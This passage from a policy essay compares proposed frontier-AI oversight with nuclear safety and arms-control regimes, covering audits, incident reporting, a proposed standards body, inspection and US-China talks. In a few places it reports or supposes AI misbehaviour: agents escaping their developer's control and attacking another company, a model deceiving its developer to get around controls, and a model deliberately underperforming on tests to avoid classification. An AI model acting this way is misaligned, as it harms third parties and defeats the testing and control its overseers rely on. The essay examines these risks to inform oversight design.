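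Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies have since agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date.

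The four layers resemble what a well-run nuclear operator does for itself, and the second and third could be very useful if the auditors are good. But the Accord gives auditors no regulator to turn to if the board ignores a serious warning. Lee and Hedlin point out that it also doesn't require companies to notify the government of incidents. The administration's "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. The Accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

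### Independence, staff and money

Many of the bodies that oversee AI are close to those that promote it, as Japan's nuclear regulator was before Fukushima. The main federal testing centre in the United States, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a government department that also promotes the technology industry. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office both supervises general-purpose models and promotes AI in Europe. China divides oversight among several bodies, including the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans economic development.

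New York's arrangement is more promising. Its office will be inside a financial regulator, and large developers will pay for its administration through compulsory assessments. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, likewise recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, which must pay even if they dislike its decisions.

CAISSI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute, according to Lee and Hedlin. They also cite Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable American models released in 2025 and one British model. That gives CAISSI about $250,000 per model. The NRC had about $950 million in 2025, or roughly $10 million for each of the country's 95 reactors, about 40 times what CAISSI has per model. The comparison is crude, because most of the 59 models are probably harmless and the NRC also regulates other uses of radioactive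 material. But thoroughly testing one frontier model for several kinds of danger could easily cost several times $250,000.

The European Commission's AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on the most capable models. Sweden's radiation regulator has about three times as many people to oversee six reactors and do its other work. Skills matter more than numbers, and the Commission has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it supervises, which can pay far more.

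In China, the authorities have power over companies but often lack the expertise to use it well. Lee and Hedlin write that many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records. Britain has good testers, but they have little authority.

### Reporting incidents and paying for them

A reporting duty helps only if it covers the right incidents. New York's definition of an incident, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

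OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If the law had applied then, OpenAI could still have argued that neither of these definitions fitted, because nobody was injured and the agents were taking part in a hacking test. New York's office will also take reports from the public, as IRMI notes, so a victim like Hugging Face could alert the office before the developer knew its agents were responsible.

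Incident reporting rules elsewhere also have gaps. In the EU, the duty to report depends largely on whether an incident causes serious harm or disrupts critical infrastructure. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents could apply to an AI system that attacks a network, but officials did not write them for loss of control. A British developer has no specific duty to report an AI incident to the institute.

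Liability is the least developed of the six conditions. New York's attorney general can enforce its AI law, but victims can sue only under other laws. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by an AI system will not have to prove that the developer was careless, but may still have to prove that the system was defective and caused the injury. None of the four jurisdictions requires frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe, so they have no equivalent of the insurer that gives American nuclear operators a financial reason to listen to their reviewers.

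### Who reviews the reviewers

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, countries review one another's regulators. Several AI arrangements look similar, but they mostly examine models or companies:

| Arrangement | Who reviews | Who sees the result | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Government institutes, testing together | The institutes, and the public in summary | Nothing binding |
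| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody formally; members exchange warnings | Members | Each member decides |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts working inside a company | The company, and others if it agrees | The company decides |
| White House Accord | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | A committee of the company's board | The committee should get the problem fixed |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body's testers, with federal agencies and laboratories | The body and those agencies | At first nothing binding; later, no US release |

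The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Its members have run the same tests on the same models to see why their results differ. This helps countries that may one day have to trust one another's assessments. But unlike a nuclear review mission, the network does not check whether a member's regulator is independent or has enough staff.

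Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which may help one company avoid another's mistakes. Unlike nuclear operators, they do not inspect one another's internal operations.

Embedded evaluators are an attempt to get similar access without using competitors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed his company to hosting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's team arrived only after the July attack, whereas evaluators who were there all the time might have understood the early warning signs that OpenAI's staff misread. However, the commitments are voluntary, so a company could restrict the evaluators' access when they become inconvenient. A legal right to report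 serious concerns to a regulator would make them much harder to ignore.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made the most detailed proposal. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body's board would include independent technical experts, and AI companies would probably provide most of its funding.

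The body would use benchmarks, not FLOP, to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception, and update its tests perhaps every quarter. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could sell a model in the United States only if it had passed them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

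This last stage would give the body the kind of legal backing that INPO gets from the NRC. It would also make the body's independence much more important, because the companies that pay for it would need its approval. Hassabis expects the body to consult developers on the first tests and later to write its own in secret, so that companies cannot train models to pass them. A model that deliberately underperforms could still avoid being classified as frontier. Tests shortly before release would also miss failures during development, such as the July attack.

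Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on the US aviation regulator, that could block a release from the beginning. That would avoid the conflict over funding, but it would need a law. Hassabis's plan can start without one, which may explain its appeal to people who usually oppose regulation. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought it had merit. The magazine also cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering such a body.

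Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed watchdog to be working before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The dates the White House announced on 3 December are for company auditors and board committees, not the watchdog.

Other countries may not accept an American body as a judge. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign developers would submit to it, except to sell in the United States. A similar problem arose at a G7 meeting in 2026, where AI companies offered to share standard-setting with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer but involving governments and civil society in writing the standards.

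### Should countries have different rules?

Different national rules could make AI safer, because one regulator may catch what another misses. Suppose five regulators test the same dangerous model, each has a 60% chance of recognising the danger, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one recognises it is about 99%, compared with 60% for a single world regulator with the same skill.

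But the effect of a refusal depends on the developer. If one refusal persuades it to withdraw the model everywhere, the strictest regulator protects everyone, and the chance of stopping the model is 99%. If the developer instead releases the model wherever it still can, the most lenient regulator exposes everyone. Stopping the model then takes five refusals, and the chance falls to about 8%.

Large markets push developers toward the first case. The EU's rules apply to anyone who offers a model there, wherever the company is based. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three similar state laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate across the whole country. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr to apply this market pressure on a larger scale. Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would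 join EU members in making access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits.

Market access gives regulators less power over models that companies use only internally. A developer could train a dangerous system in a lenient country, use it only for its own research and sell a safer one elsewhere. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but a country with weak rules would have no reason to ask for them.

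Developers may also be able to change the rules without moving. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a version that mainly requires notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since the governor already had doubts about the original law when he signed it.

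Congress could settle this problem in the United States through the FRONTIER Act. The original bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a revised version would override only weaker state laws. This seems clearly better for safety, because states could still experiment with stricter rules and a developer would gain nothing by moving to a lenient state.

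Such a law would be hard to pass even after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it would need 60 votes in the Senate, or 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a Trump veto. If every Democrat voted for it, the bill would need four Republican senators to pass, but overriding a veto would take 11, plus about 31 Republicans in the House.

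## Which states would accept inspection, and what follows a breach

Even if the United States passed a strong AI law, China would have to trust American regulators to enforce it, and the United States would still have to trust Chinese regulators to oversee Chinese AI. International inspection is supposed to solve this problem. But the NPT exempts both countries, as nuclear-weapon states, from compulsory nuclear inspection, so an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the kind of state where the IAEA is weakest.

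### The five exempt states

Inspectors in Japan or Brazil check that the state is keeping its promise not to make nuclear weapons. The five recognised weapon states are exempt partly because the treaty lets them keep their weapons, so inspectors have no equivalent promise to verify.

Other countries still resented the exemption of nuclear-weapon states from mandatory inspection. In the 1960s West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would burden their plants and expose their secrets while American competitors avoided inspection. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to accept safeguards on all US nuclear activities except those with direct significance for national security. The other four weapon states later made their own offers. Each state stays in control because it can remove facilities from the list it opens to inspection. The IAEA inspects only a few of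 the remaining facilities, since its budget is limited and inspecting an American power reactor does little to stop the spread of weapons.

A voluntary offer might be useful for AI in the same way. If the United States opened a few commercial data centres to inspectors, other governments could see whether inspection harmed the owners' business. They would learn nothing about military data centres or any others the government had not offered.

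Exempting the leading powers from inspection would do more damage in AI than it does in the nuclear field. The NPT's main purpose was to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and inspectors could do most of that work without entering American or Soviet plants. The most capable AI models come mainly from the United States and China. An inspectorate that exempted both could search Brazil and Japan for secret projects, but it would miss most of the training runs that people worry about.

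An AI agreement could instead apply the same rule to every state, as MIRI's draft would. The two leading states would then have to give up something they already have. The NPT never set a deadline for the weapon states to do so.

### What the other states got in return

The states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection. In return, Article IV of the NPT recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised them access to equipment, materials and knowledge. Under Article VI, all parties agreed to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and disarmament. The United States and Russia have since dismantled most of their Cold War weapons, but together they still have more than 10,000 warheads.

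The treaty is only one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risks at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, recalls in the magazine Asterisk that President Kennedy warned in 1963 of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. There are nine today. Robichaud describes the treaty in its early years as "more signal than barrier" and gives much of the credit to other pressures. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that gave up their nuclear ambitions, exporters tightened their controls after India's nuclear test in 1974, and states that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. Governments also came to believe that a respectable country did not need nuclear weapons.

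For AI, the closest equivalents of reactors and fuel are chips, model weights and access to models hosted on a supplier's computers. The supplier can cut off hosted access within minutes. Chips keep working for years, but their owner eventually needs new ones. Once a state has a copy of the weights, the supplier can't take them back. India showed nuclear suppliers how much the ability to withdraw supplies matters when it made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Hosted access therefore looks like the safest thing to offer in exchange for inspection, though customers might dislike it because a foreign supplier could cut them off in an unrelated dispute.

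An offer of this kind could attract many countries that have no frontier developers, but it is less likely to attract China. Advanced chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer, but American policy is moving towards restricting China's access to them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own industry. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, but if it catches up, American chips will be a weak incentive to accept inspection.

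The United States and nine other countries, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI technology from theft and illegal transfer, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles". The signatories could one day supply technology to states that accept inspection, much as nuclear exporters came to require safeguards on what they sold. For now, their cooperation seems to be mainly a way to keep technology from rivals.

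### Inspection between rivals

The United States and China probably each want a limit on the other most of all, and the NPT is a poor model for that. The treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other are a better one.

New START, the last of these, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts showed them its warheads under covers, so that they could count the warheads without seeing their design. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks a year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile within a year,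 and an 88% chance within two.

No international agency took part in the inspections of American and Russian missiles. A state that suspected cheating could complain to a joint commission and, if that failed, stop cooperating or leave the treaty. Both sides had the same duties. Inspectors checked the number of weapons and had no say over safety, such as whether a missile might explode in its silo. The United States and China could similarly check a limit on training compute by examining chips and network cables without reading any code.

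However, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, but did not accept on-site inspection of missiles until a 1987 treaty. In the meantime, each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos without permission. Satellites are much worse at showing what the computers in a building are doing. The United States and China would therefore find it harder to agree on limits first and add inspectors 15 years later.

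New START also shows how reciprocal inspection can end. The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. By January 2023 the US State Department could no longer determine whether Russia was within the warhead limit. The next month Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States later withheld its own data in response. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

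Because inspections were reciprocal, each country had a reason to admit inspectors as long as it wanted to inspect the other. Russia evidently valued inspecting the other country less once the two were on opposite sides of a war. An AI agreement between the United States and China could fail in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, which is also when each would most want to know what the other was training.

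In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen. TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward new model* reports that they issued a declaration on peace and expressed their commitment to strategic stability. These are much smaller steps than letting one another's officers inspect the inside of a missile.

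### Iran, from the finding to the consequence

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants. The IAEA investigated and found that Iran had hidden work on enrichment for 18 years. The agency's Board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation.

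The sanctions helped produce a deal. Under the 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg. It also accepted closer inspection, and the other countries lifted many of their sanctions. Unusually, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

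Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that Iran had conceded too little for what it received. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% and had stopped applying its Additional Protocol.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States then bombed the main enrichment sites. The Board's resolution had authorised neither attack. In late August Britain, France and Germany invoked the 2015 agreement's clause for restoring UN sanctions. The sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20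 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

By late 2026 the inspectors knew very little about Iran's most sensitive nuclear material. They visited the Bushehr power reactor in September but had no access to Iran's other facilities. In November the agency reported that it could not confirm that no declared material had been diverted. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of verification, not evidence of diversion. The agency last estimated Iran's stock for 13 June 2025, at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to check such material every month but had not seen it for 17 months.

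Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. The attacks prevented the visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

At the IAEA Board's November meeting, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim rather than the aggressor, according to the Iranian state media outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has told the agency that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). Grossi, the IAEA's head, says Iran is legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor,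 *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026), and he has proposed a gradual return to inspections.

Grossi is right about the law, but a government whose declared sites have been bombed has an obvious reason not to tell anyone where it keeps the rest of its uranium. Governments deciding whether to give an AI inspectorate a list of their data centres would probably remember this.

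### Inspectors report and states enforce

Wasil concluded in 2024, before the attacks on Iran, that inspectors can gather and report evidence, but governments decide how to respond, and the most powerful ones can block any response. Wasil finds the same pattern at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has stronger inspection powers than the IAEA. Its members can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site at as little as 12 hours' notice, although no state did so in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights because Syria had used chemical weapons, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, it imposed its own sanctions, and no official OPCW investigation followed.

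The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, so an AI inspectorate that reported to the Council could do little about a breach by either.

Wasil does not conclude that inspection is useless. A trusted body gives governments facts they can use in negotiations, as the IAEA did over Iran in the 2000s. It can also clear a state of suspicion. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded anyway, but the finding was correct and gave other governments a good reason to stay out of the war.

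Credible findings can even deter cheating without anyone to enforce the rules. In the earlier example of two rivals, a country that hurried alone came out 3 units ahead, because it gained an advantage worth 5 and bore 2 units of added risk. If both hurried, each lost 4. Suppose both promise to be careful, and inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to hurry too. The expected result of cheating is then

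3(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 3 − 7*q*

A country no longer gains by cheating once *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%. The threat to respond is believable because the honest country loses 4 if it also hurries and 7 if it stays careful. But carrying out the threat raises the added risk of catastrophe from two percentage points to four. A false accusation could start the same race, so both countries would have reason to want inspectors whose findings they trusted.

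All this depends on detecting the breach in time. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council three and a half years after its plants were revealed. In the earlier example of a secret project with 1,000 chips, the developers could wait two years for better algorithms and still finish their model within three years, before a process as slow as Iran's reached the Council.

Governments could agree on penalties in advance, with a clause like the one that brought back the sanctions on Iran. For example, if inspectors found that a state had breached the agreement, its supply of chips could be cut automatically. Automatic penalties would be fast, but they would work only against a state that needed something from the others. They would also put pressure on the inspectors, because their technical report would in effect decide whether to impose sanctions.

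Wasil expects compliance to rise and fall with politics, and hopes only that an agreement would last long enough for researchers to learn how to build very capable AI safely. By that standard, the 2015 agreement with Iran was a partial success because it held for about three years.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither had publicly accepted foreign inspection.

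| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI risks | Agreed | Agreed |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should stay under human control; no specific military limits |
| Slowing development | Rejects rules that would "stifle" AI | No public offer to slow down |
| Inspection of chips, data centres or models | Not publicly accepted | Not publicly accepted |

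The first round of talks took place in September as part of negotiations on tariffs and trade, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Trade officials can offer concessions that safety experts cannot, so trade negotiations may be a useful place to bargain over chips, but a quarrel about tariffs could hold up the talks on AI.

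Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the U.S. and Chinese governments have not explained what counts as an incident or how much they would tell each other. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that stray AI agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. A message saying so would be more convincing if the recipient could check it, but the channel does not seem to provide a way to do that.

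Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Monitoring would be hard even with full access, because an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it leaves the same record as one who thinks carefully. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according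 to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN.

Trump has said that he and Xi both want regulations on AI. At the same summit, though, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two statements are compatible if he means that each country should regulate its own companies.

China has been friendlier to international bodies. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. But supporting an organisation is a much smaller commitment than admitting its inspectors. China's leaders also want faster adoption of AI, and plan for AI agents and similar products to reach 90% of potential users by 2030. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

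The arrangements the two governments have accepted look more like nuclear safety than safeguards. The incident channel resembles the 1986 convention on early notification, and Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of good practice in testing models, much as regulators exchange advice under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Under the nuclear template, the two governments would inspect each other for diversion and deal with accidents at home, but so far they have started by cooperating on accidents.
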